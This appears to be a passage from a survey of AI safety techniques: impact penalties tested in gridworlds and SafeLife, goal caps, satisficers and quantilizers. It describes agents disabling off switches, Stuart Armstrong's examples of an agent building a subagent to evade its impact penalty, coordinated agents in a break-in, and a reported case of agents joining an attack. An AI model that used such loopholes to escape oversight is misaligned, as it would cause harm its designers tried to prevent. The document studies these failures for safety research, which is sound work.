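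### Gridworld experiments

Researchers first compared these choices in gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested three of them:

- In Sushi, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without taking the dish off the belt.
- In Vase, the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks.
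- In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can move it back.

Each agent's score ranges from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best safe behaviour, averaged over 20 training runs. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting.

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the present step |
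|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase (offsetting) | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box (lasting damage) | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In Sushi and Vase, an agent with the wrong baseline behaved worse than an agent with no penalty, because the penalty created a reason to take the sushi or put the vase back. The AUP measure gave much the same pattern.

The simpler penalty, based only on the agent's ability to return to the baseline, scored 0 in Box with all three baselines. Moving the box in either direction is irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of it, so both routes received the maximum penalty. In Sushi, the same fault happened to protect the person's meal. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so it gained nothing by interfering.

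The agents' behavior also depended on details of the measure. With inaction from the start as the baseline, relative reachability did not cause offsetting if γ was 1 and the penalty counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so under those settings it incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. But with the same baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for all changes did not.

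For every combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance, which the agents couldn't observe. This makes the failures more convincing than the successes. A score of 0 means that none of the eight strengths worked, but even when one did, designers outside a laboratory wouldn't have this measure to help them find it.

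Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds, removing one feature of AUP at a time to see what each contributed. They used 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67. The agent should avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Version | Tests failed |
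|---|---|
| AUP with all its features | None |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction from the start | Vase |
| Counting losses only | Off switch |
| No look-ahead for delayed effects | Off switch |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, vase |

Relative reachability did badly here partly because Turner and colleagues tested it against a baseline of inaction from the start and counted only losses. They expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The results are therefore better evidence about those two choices than about whether reachability or random goals make the better measure. AUP has a practical advantage because relative reachability requires an estimate for every pair of states, while five random goals were enough for AUP in the crate test.

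The agents that passed all five tests had perfect models of their gridworlds. Each gridworld has at most dozens of states and one possible side effect, which occurs immediately. Larger tests were needed to find out whether an agent could avoid side effects when it had to learn its estimates.

### Tests in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built such a test from Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A small disturbance can spread far under these rules.

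A SafeLife agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells, then leaves by an exit. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect its reward, many of which are so fragile that a careless agent destroys them.

Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects by letting the game run on after the agent had finished and comparing this with a separate run in which the agent had never acted. They measured how far the green cells would have to move to turn their typical arrangement in one run into their typical arrangement in the other. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing. They used this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would just learn to protect green cells.

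The experiment compared agents trained with no penalty to agents trained with a crude one, which subtracted λ from the reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each agent played each of 100 test levels ten times. In the table, performance is the share of available task points earned, and side effects are a fraction of the greatest possible damage.

| Task | λ | Performance | Damage to green patterns |
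|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Build patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Build patterns | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Remove red cells | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Remove red cells | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Remove red cells | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

On these levels, nothing changed unless the agent changed it. The penalty reduced damage but increasingly hurt performance on the task. The results were much worse on levels with "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random. On the removal task, a λ of 0.5 lowered damage to green patterns only from 0.28 to 0.23, while disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91. The average game lengthened from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. Every new yellow cell departed from the starting state, so the agent had a reason to keep destroying them. The same interference occurred in Sushi, which is a much smaller world.

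The penalty failed differently in a third task, in which the agent only had to walk to the exit. With no penalty, agents reached the exit in 64% of games. With a λ of just 0.1, they reached it in 6.7% and did no less damage.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife. A random goal defined over billions of states would take the agent too long to learn, so they used a single auxiliary goal that it could learn. The agent first took 100,000 random steps. A neural network trained on its observations learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each position. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

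They compared it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

An agent with a crude penalty like Wainwright and Eckersley's did less damage than an AUP agent on two of the levels without spawners, but it earned less reward. Near spawners, it usually earned none and wandered erratically. AUP penalizes the agent only slightly for changes it can easily reverse, such as pushing a crate aside and putting it back, so it leaves the agent freer to work.

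In the main comparison, the agents were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on, which favours all of them. In a further experiment with the easy building task, AUP's worst setting produced fewer side effects than no penalty even when every game used a new level. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain this, but they suspect that one goal can be enough because destroying a pattern tends to lower what an agent can achieve on most goals at once.

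### How strong the penalty should be

A penalty that is too strong stops the agent from doing its task. In the gridworlds, the agent could achieve nothing on its auxiliary goals once a game had ended, so reaching the exit incurred the full penalty of λ. The exit gave a reward of 1, so an agent with a λ above 1 never went there. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the AUP agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. If the penalty is too weak, the agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser.

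Turner describes the strength as an exchange rate R between impact and utility. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact / R

A higher R allows more impact for each unit of utility, so it corresponds to a lower λ. In his example, one catastrophic plan has an impact of 4.5 and the highest utility, 6. This is only a proxy utility, because the designers failed to correctly describe what they wanted. The agent chooses the plan once R is above 1.5.

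Suppose the agent can also do nothing, carry out a small plan with an impact of 1.7 and a utility of 3, or carry out a larger plan with an impact of 3 and a utility of 5.

| R | Do nothing | Small plan | Larger plan | Catastrophe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | −3 | Do nothing |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | −1.5 | Small plan |
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.5 | Larger plan |
| 2 | 0 | 2.15 | 3.5 | 3.75 | Catastrophe |

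The catastrophe is better than doing nothing when R is above 0.75. But by then the agent has a better option in the larger plan, and switching from it to the catastrophe would add only 1 unit of utility for 1.5 units of impact, so the agent switches only when R passes 1.5 / 1 = 1.5. Good safe plans therefore raise the value of R at which the agent chooses a catastrophe.

Turner recommends starting with a very low R, at which the agent does nothing, and raising it slowly until the agent does its job well enough. The designers then don't need to know in advance which values of R would allow a catastrophe, as long as they stop before they reach them. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure and doubted that it was safe, because the designers might loosen the penalty a million times with no result, then on the next step skip past the useful plans to a dangerous one.

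Turner gives a condition under which the designers can stop raising R in time to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no impact. A catastrophe with an impact of 10 can gain at most 1 over doing nothing, so the agent won't choose it until R is at least 10. Suppose there is also a satisfactory plan with an impact of 1, and its utility is at least 0.3 higher than that of any unsatisfactory plan. The agent will prefer this plan to every unsatisfactory one by the time R reaches 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. After the agent starts doing useful work, the designers can therefore triple R before they risk a catastrophe.

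This margin is a ratio, so it doesn't protect designers who start R too high or raise it too much at a time. If they started at an R of 20 in this example, the agent might choose the catastrophe on its first attempt. Turner suggests starting R at a small, familiar impact, such as that of making one paperclip, and raising it by that amount each time. The condition also assumes that every catastrophe has a much higher measured impact than the plans the designers want. If the agent can find a catastrophic plan with a low measured impact, it may choose that plan while R is still low.

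## Where impact penalties fail

An impact penalty deters an agent only from plans that score as high-impact. A good baseline stops the agent from interfering with other people or undoing its own work, but a harmful plan can still have a low measured impact. For example, the damage may occur after impact is measured, or a machine the agent built may cause it.

### Damage that comes later

Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it five turns later. Under the present-step baseline, the agent compares this with doing nothing for one turn. After that turn the vase is intact either way, and an agent that wanted to keep it intact could still take it off the belt, so the penalty is close to zero. The agent also incurs no penalty when the vase breaks, because the agent is doing nothing by then, and doing nothing is never penalized under this baseline.

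The usual fix is a rollout, which simulates several more turns. AUP used one to detect the agent disabling its off switch. A five-turn rollout would detect the falling vase, but a three-turn rollout would miss it. Some harms will take longer to appear than any rollout length the designers choose.

Designers of impact penalties also have to decide what the agent does during the simulated turns. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the agent does nothing in AUP's rollouts. A robot that jumps over a puddle then can't prepare for its landing in the simulation, so it may be penalized for a fall that would never happen. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, which would include the landing. But the penalty would then change whenever the policy did, so the agent would be learning from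 a shifting reward.

Do-nothing rollouts have another fault when the agent intends to clean up after itself. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the door stays open in the simulation. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it.

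Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that lets the robot close the door but doesn't encourage it to put a rescued vase back on the belt. The open door is only a means to the task, whose purpose is to save the vase. Designers with a causal graph of the situation could let the agent undo anything except the effects of reaching its goal. This works for tasks with a definite end, but Lindner and colleagues leave the problem open for tasks in which the agent earns reward bit by bit.

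### The second agent

AUP measures power by what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the earlier proposal for low-impact AI, argues that an agent can evade this measure by building another agent. His simplest example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), is a robot in a long corridor whose task is to get a robot onto a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters, and any robot that enters an alcove can teleport anywhere from then on.

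The designers don't want the robot to gain this power, so they give it an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that robots can reach only by teleporting. If each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the robot can get 0.9³, or about 0.73, from this goal when it is two moves from a teleporter, and 0.9², or 0.81, when it is one move away. Moving closer therefore incurs a penalty. If the penalty is strong enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, as the designers hoped.

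But if there are spare parts nearby, the robot can build a second robot without moving any closer to a teleporter. Its quickest way to reach the red button is still to go there itself, so its attainable reward doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty under the present-step baseline, while the second robot walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. This is the better plan if walking would take more than three turns longer than building, because the second robot needs two moves to reach a teleporter and one to use it.

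The first robot also has to avoid a penalty when it switches the second one on. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020), it does this by programming the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During those two turns, the second robot can't affect what the first one could achieve.

The laboratory agent could do something similar. It was penalized for seizing the power grid because controlling it would have helped with the agent's auxiliary goals. Suppose the agent instead writes a program that seizes the grid, uses it only for the calculation, and ignores all other instructions. If the program also leaves the agent exactly as able as before to freeze samples, light the building and run simulations, the penalty is zero and the plan scores 1, compared with 0.90 for leaving the grid alone.

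Rollouts prevent some versions of this. If they simulate the first agent doing nothing, the second agent can't distinguish the simulation from reality, since the first agent really is doing nothing. The second agent then has to keep its promise to preserve the first one's abilities, so it is never completely unconstrained. But if the rollouts simulate a policy that the first agent doesn't really follow, the second agent can promise to preserve those abilities only under that policy, and it will never have to keep the promise.

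When the baseline is inaction from the start, the first agent can't escape the penalty just by standing still. But the measure considers only what the first agent could achieve if it switched to an auxiliary goal. A second agent can therefore walk past the red button without a penalty, as long as it wouldn't obey an order to step on it. If it would obey, its power counts as the first agent's. So the first agent has to give up some control over the second to evade the penalty on gains in power.

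Penalties for losing power have the opposite effect. If the first agent gives its legs to the second, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty, unless the second agent would go there when told to. When the penalty covers both gains and losses, Armstrong describes a second agent that would obey just slowly enough to keep the first agent's measured power at its old level. He compares this to keeping very little cash in your pocket but always carrying a bank card. In his most extreme example, the second agent shuts the first in a box and promises to obey orders that the first will never give.

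Designers might try to add the second agent's power to the measure, but they would first have to define what counts as an agent. The second machine might make no choices and just run in a straight line. It could even be a boulder rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if a boulder decided to turn.

The first agent can avoid the penalty without a second agent if it can restrict itself. For example, a robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the red button without being penalized, because it could no longer reach the button. The designers wanted the penalty to keep the agent from having certain powers, but in these examples the agent only has to arrange never to use them in certain ways.

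Armstrong built these examples by hand, each with a single auxiliary goal. He concedes that a large set of goals would add many constraints, but argues that a more capable agent would have more ways to meet them, and that the second agent only has to reduce the penalty. One reader thought that building something that would later weaken the first agent should incur a large penalty. Turner accepted the problem and called it "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He thought it came from how the measure was designed, and hoped that researchers could find a better definition of an agent's own power.

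Research on shutdown faces a similar problem. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) discusses five requirements, listed in 2015, for an agent with a shutdown button. One is that the agent should have a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. The 2015 work includes a proof that none of the designs it considered met this requirement. Holtman presents a design and proves that it meets all five in a large set of "non-hostile universes". His proof concerns obedience to correction, so an agent with this design could still do a lot of damage before anyone pressed the button.

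### Plans that the agent later abandons

Armstrong's series *Subagents and impact measures*, which includes these examples, also has two posts on time inconsistency. An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan and later prefers to do something else, even though nothing unexpected has happened. This can occur when an agent measures the impact of its whole plan from the present moment and then replans as it goes.

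Suppose groceries are worth 5, leaving the front door open has an impact of 1, and closing it takes effort worth 0.1. Before the robot leaves, fetching the groceries and closing the door scores 4.9, while fetching them and leaving the door open scores 4, so it plans to close the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open, so closing it counts as a change with an impact of 1. Closing the door then scores −1.1 and leaving it open scores 0, so the robot abandons its plan. If it had foreseen this, it would have had a reason to commit itself to closing the door in advance, perhaps by fitting the door with a spring.

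The same fault can let an agent do much more damage than it planned. Suppose the agent at the village reservoir gains 6 for each unit of water it takes, and its impact is the square of the amount by which it lowers the reservoir. Its best plan is to take 3 units and stop, which scores 18 − 9 = 9. But after taking them, it measures impact from the lowered reservoir, so its best plan is to take another 3. After four rounds it has taken 12 units. If impact is measured from the full reservoir, taking 12 units scores 72 − 144 = −72, while doing nothing scores 0.

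Designers can prevent this by fixing the baseline at the start, but then the agent may undo its own good work. They can also penalize each action separately and have the agent count all future penalties when it plans, as AUP does. With fixed auxiliary goals and a fixed penalty strength, the agent then has no reason to change its plan later. This makes the agent consistent, but not necessarily safer. At the reservoir, taking one unit at a time would gain 6 and incur a penalty of 1 at every step, so the agent would plan from the beginning to take all the water.

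### What the measure counts

AUP's designers chose auxiliary goals at random and hoped that they would overlap with what people care about. Such overlap is plausible in a gridworld, where little can change except a few objects that somebody might want. In 2019 Turner posted the question *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures?* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. One researcher replied that, in the real world, random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

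Suppose an agent has 100 auxiliary goals, 98 about the air and 2 about the tissue samples, and can attain the same reward on each. If opening a window changes the attainable reward on each air goal by 10%, the changes add up to 9.8% of the total attainable reward. Thawing the samples reduces the attainable reward on the other two goals to zero, but that is only 2% of the total. By this measure, opening the window has almost five times as much impact as destroying the samples.

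A coarser description of the world would help, since an agent that can't perceive air molecules can't form goals about them. But the same researcher pointed out that people have trouble perceiving some things that matter to them, such as poisonous gas in a room. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced agent might predict the results of its actions better if it changed how it represents the world, so the designers may also lose control of the description.

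Small actions can also have large effects that nobody can predict. If somebody takes a different route to work, different people may eventually be born. A penalty that compares one course of events with another would then count almost every action as a huge change. A strong penalty would stop the agent from doing anything, and a weak one wouldn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. According to Lindner and colleagues, this matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing weapons, have such effects, because the agent can do its normal work without them.

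They suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, instead of single courses of events, but in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did this. Comparing probabilities would also create a loophole, because an agent penalized only for effects it can predict might deliberately cause damage through effects it can't. Designers could limit how well the agent predicts the consequences of its actions, but that would make it less useful.

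The researcher who raised the problem of air molecules doubted that any useful measure could ignore human values completely, but didn't think this ruled out the approach. A measure would still be worth having if it were easier to design than a full account of what people want. One method infers people's preferences from the state of the world before the agent acts. For example, if a vase is intact in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over.

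### Low impact and harmlessness

Even a perfect measure of change wouldn't measure harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with leaving the plant off. Several reactions make the same product, but some release harmless waste such as oxygen and others release poison.

Suppose production is worth 100 a day with either of two reactions. One releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and the other 1 tonne of poison.

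| Penalty per tonne | Oxygen reaction | Poison reaction | Plant off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 | 0 | Poison |
| 5 | 50 | 95 | 0 | Poison |
| 50 | −400 | 50 | 0 | Poison |
| 150 | −1,400 | −50 | 0 | Plant off |

No penalty strength makes the agent choose the harmless reaction. The designers could give poison a higher weight than oxygen, or add an auxiliary goal such as keeping the river drinkable. But they would then have to know which changes are bad, and impact penalties were attractive because they didn't require a list of harms.

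The penalty also discourages good changes. If the plant's AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would count against using it. A cure for a common disease would change millions of lives, and the better it worked, the larger the penalty would be. The counterfactual measure of harm avoids this because it counts only what makes people worse off, but it needs a model of what each person values.

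An agent sometimes has to make a large change to prevent harm. If an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, it will probably crash, so inaction isn't a safe baseline. Designers could instead use a policy that experts know to be safe, but Lindner and colleagues note that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They consider finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control an open problem, and think designers have to solve it before using impact penalties for such tasks.

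One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that AUP avoided part of this difficulty by aiming only to prevent catastrophes. But an agent designed only to avoid catastrophes might still do serious damage while inventing a better widget, so it would suit only work important enough to justify that risk, such as reducing the chance of human extinction.

Rohin Shah, whose newsletter the discussion quotes, argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, meaning independent of human values, while also preventing every catastrophe and still letting the AI do useful things. He thought impact researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and had not yet faced how much less useful these would make the AI. The chemical plant illustrates his point, because the only setting that stops the poison also stops production.

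### Is the approach worth pursuing?

Turner had asked his question because of a comment by Oliver Habryka, who thought that work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Habryka recommended a grant for Turner anyway because he wanted to support Turner's way of doing research. Turner's list of reasons for pessimism includes commercial pressure. An impact penalty takes time to implement and slows training, so a developer in a hurry may leave it out. If many developers have powerful AI and only the penalty keeps it safe, the first one to set the penalty too low could cause a catastrophe.

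Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection. He expected AI to make the world increasingly complicated until people no longer understood it well enough to steer it. People would then want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technology, all of which involve large changes. He saw no sense in which the terrible outcomes in such a world would have a higher objective impact than the good ones. He thought low impact would matter if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and worried only about doing so by accident, but he considered this unlikely.

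Several people in the discussion doubted that researchers could separate impact from the rest of alignment. One argued that an impact measure would need almost the same description of the world that people use to judge outcomes. Once an AI had learned that description, it could learn people's values directly and wouldn't need the penalty. This participant called the view an impression, not a firm belief. Another was also pessimistic about solving impact on its own, but thought that asking an AI how different two outcomes are, instead of which is better, might help teach it about the world.

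In *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, Matthew Barnett defends a more modest role for impact penalties. He notes that critics often fault them for not solving a problem they weren't designed to solve. He describes four scenarios in which they might help, without claiming that the research is especially tractable or important. The researcher who had raised the air-molecule problem wanted to test the measures in environments larger than gridworlds, such as Atari games, to find out whether the problems were fatal.

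The later SafeLife experiments were a test of this kind, and they count against the claim that AUP works only in tiny worlds. But SafeLife is still a game on a grid, and the researchers chose in advance which cells counted toward the side-effect score. Success there doesn't answer Christiano's objection or Armstrong's argument about agents that can build and program others.

Turner was fairly optimistic in 2020, when he ended a series of forum posts on impact, written as TurnTrout, with a list of probabilities. He gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve the problem of side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents less capable than humans. He gave only a 25% chance that there is a simple mathematical solution to avoiding catastrophes.

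His confidence soon fell. In a comment on his 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, he wrote that he wasn't optimistic about building low-impact AI by giving it an explicit low-impact objective. In 2022, after finishing his doctorate, he called AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much sooner. Another researcher who had worked on impact measures replied that they had also moved on.

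Turner's change of mind is weaker evidence against impact penalties than Armstrong's examples. Turner said that his new ideas about alignment didn't seem to give him any specific objection to the older methods. He suspected that he had been clinging to them and could admit his doubts once he had something else to hope for. Armstrong's examples identify a particular fault in the formula, so they apply to any method that uses it unchanged. Researchers were still citing the formula in 2026.

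### Language-model agents

In 2024 Turner gave a different reason why impact penalties might be unnecessary. He had expected advanced AI to come from agents trained by trial and error in simulated worlds, but language models had learned ordinary human concepts instead. He found it hard to imagine that a robot based on a language model would understand a request to clean a room and still break the vases to finish sooner. It might break a vase by accident, but a penalty based on the robot's own predictions wouldn't prevent an accident it failed to predict.

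But an agent can understand what people want and still not act on it, as happened when the OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Turner still saw a possible use for AUP in language-model agents, which could check with a person before doing anything with a high measured impact. Lindner and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2021 that a high penalty could be a signal to ask the designer for feedback. A person could then approve valuable tasks that require large changes, but the agent would have no reason to ask about the poisonous waste or the second agent, because their measured impact is low. Turner added that simply telling the agent to check in might work just as well.

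An attack by hundreds of agents would also be a problem for the measure. Suppose 700 agents join a break-in that would succeed with 699. If each agent compares joining with doing nothing, and assumes the others will act the same either way, its own impact is close to zero. Each agent's penalty is therefore small, and none has a reason to alert anyone, although together they do all the damage. Designers could instead compare the attack with a world in which none of the agents had acted, but they would then have to decide which programs belong to the group, including whether to count any that the agents had built.

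## Capping the value of the goal

Harm weights, fixed limits and impact penalties all count against a plan. Designers can also limit how much a plan can gain. In titotal's simplest example, an agent has a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip. A second paperclip is worth nothing, so the agent has no use for the rest of the world's metal.

Larger caps can work too. Suppose the agent can either make a million paperclips at the factory for certain or try to take over the world, with a 1% chance of making 10³⁰ paperclips and a 99% chance of making none. Without a cap, the takeover is worth an expected 10²⁸ paperclips. If paperclips beyond the first million add no value, the takeover is worth only 10,000, so the agent uses the factory. Designers who want more paperclips can run the agent again.

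Making the goal less important wouldn't have this effect, because it would reduce the value of both plans equally, whereas a cap reduces only the value of plans that exceed it.

A cap does nothing to prevent harmful plans that don't overshoot. The laboratory agent's goal was already capped, since finishing the calculation was worth 1 and no outcome was worth more. The agent still switched off the freezer, because that raised its chance of finishing from 90% to 91%.

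### Endless checking

Bostrom makes a related objection in his book *Superintelligence*. An agent told to make a million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, because it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and the agent is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. A recount that raises its confidence to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to its expected utility, and the next recount might add 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a maximiser with nothing else to do will keep counting and building computers to count with.

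The agent will stop if effort lowers its utility. If each recount subtracts 0.0001, the agent makes the first one and skips the second. The cap helps because once the agent is 99.9% sure, all further checks together can add at most 0.001 to its expected utility. Any penalty above 0.001 for seizing resources would therefore deter it. But somebody has to include that penalty. A penalty on effort is a poor substitute, because using stolen computers to recount may take the agent very little effort.

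One reply to Bostrom is that the goal needs a limit in time as well as in size. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would delay the delivery. But once the milk has arrived, the agent could still turn the Earth into computers to confirm the delivery. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can change whether it succeeded.

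A goal that repeats, such as making ten million paperclips every year, might also be safe. Seizing the planet to recount this year's paperclips could provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen disaster, and either might ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, those risks are larger than the chance that the count is still wrong.

Both arguments have gaps. A deadline doesn't restrain what the agent does beforehand. For example, the laboratory agent switched off the freezer to finish by midnight. The argument about repeated goals assumes that a takeover is risky. An agent that was sure of winning might get rid of people because they could interfere with next year's paperclips.

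Each limit on an agent's goal has loopholes on its own, so titotal proposes combining several. The agent should make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any deaths or shortening anyone's life by more than ten years. An agent with only a deadline could release a machine that goes on destroying things after the agent has stopped, but the machine would probably kill someone, which the limit on deaths forbids. The combined goal may still have loopholes, but titotal expects them to be much harder to exploit.

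### Satisficers

Titotal also suggests replacing "make success as likely as possible" with "make success at least this likely". This turns the agent into a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. Once it has such a plan, it has no reason to look for a better one or to keep checking.

However, a satisficer has no reason to avoid plans that score above its threshold. If the laboratory agent accepts anything worth at least 0.9, it can leave the freezer on or switch it off, because both plans pass. Stuart Armstrong has argued that nothing in the definition stops a satisficer from choosing a maximiser's plan, since that plan meets any threshold that can be met. The satisficer could also build a maximiser to do the job, which is an acceptable plan because a program that pursues the goal without restraint is likely to achieve it.

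Raising the level a plan must reach can make the agent more likely to pick a drastic one. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible plans, of which five are drastic and score near the top, and it picks at random from those that reach the level. If 500 plans reach it, the agent picks a drastic one 1% of the time. If the designers raise the level until only ten plans reach it, the agent picks a drastic one half the time.

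### Quantilizers

The definition of a satisficer does not specify how it chooses among acceptable plans, and its safety depends on that choice. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for choosing, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of her work, calls the result a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximiser.

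Suppose that of every 1,000 people who need the medicine, 790 queue, 200 go home without it, nine break in and one tampers with the pharmacy's orders. The agent ranks these plans by their chance of success.

| Agent | Go home | Queue | Break in | Tamper | Chance of getting the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people (q = 1) | 20% | 79% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 64% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 80% |
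| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 82% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 99% |
| Maximiser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99.9% |

With a q of 0.5, the agent does much better than the average person and still rarely does harm. People seldom tamper, so the agent seldom does either, even though nobody has listed tampering as a harm.

In general, a quantilizer takes any action a with probability

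Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where D(a) is the action's probability in the trusted distribution. If q is 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely, so a catastrophe that people would cause one time in a million happens at most one time in 10,000. The expected harm can also rise at most 100 times, whatever the harm is. Taylor proved that no other strategy does better among those that limit harm in this way.

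A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser. If people almost never hand the job to a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so, however well that would work.

### What the bound needs

The trusted distribution has to be safe to start with. If one person in 50 would cause a catastrophe, an agent with a q of 0.01 could cause one every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the other conditions. He splits an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. Suppose that people's actions have an average implicit reward of at least −k, and that no action has a positive one. Then

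average true value ≥ average explicit reward − k/q

where the averages are over the quantilizer's own choices. This guarantee fails if the designers have left out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the people do 10 units of unlisted harm and the other half do 10 units of unlisted good. The average is zero, so k is zero. But if the harmful actions rank higher, a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 chooses only those and does 10 units of harm every time. If the unlisted rewards have no limit in either direction, Carey proves that only copying people gives any guarantee.

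The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that might take an action people never take. This excludes some methods that reward an agent partly for copying people and partly for scoring well, because a high enough score can make up for taking an action no person would take.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulations where the explicit reward was misleading. In one, a car had to drive out of a valley to a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which the player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. Agents that maximised the explicit reward exploited it in all three simulations, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure.

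Copying people was harder to beat. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did much better than copying in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because it was the only task without unlisted benefits. Carey's agents also had to learn from samples of human play, whereas the theorem applies to agents that can use the exact distribution. The top 1% of the hopping data contained only about 38 attempts.

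### Long and ambitious tasks

A quantilizer's small risks add up over many actions, as they do under a probability threshold for each step. Ordinary actions can also combine into a very unusual plan. An agent that quantilizes each of ten actions with a q of 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it would be without quantilizing.

The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, so that the limit of 1/q applies to the entire sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilizing for sequences of decisions and gives a fast algorithm for finding the best such policy, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder to compute than maximising. The method assumes that the unlisted costs are independent.

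Neither version is well suited to tasks that people have never managed. Suppose one in a billion research plans people might try would cure cancer. The agent would need a q of around one in a billion to find a cure reliably. The bound would then be a factor of a billion, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe could become certain.

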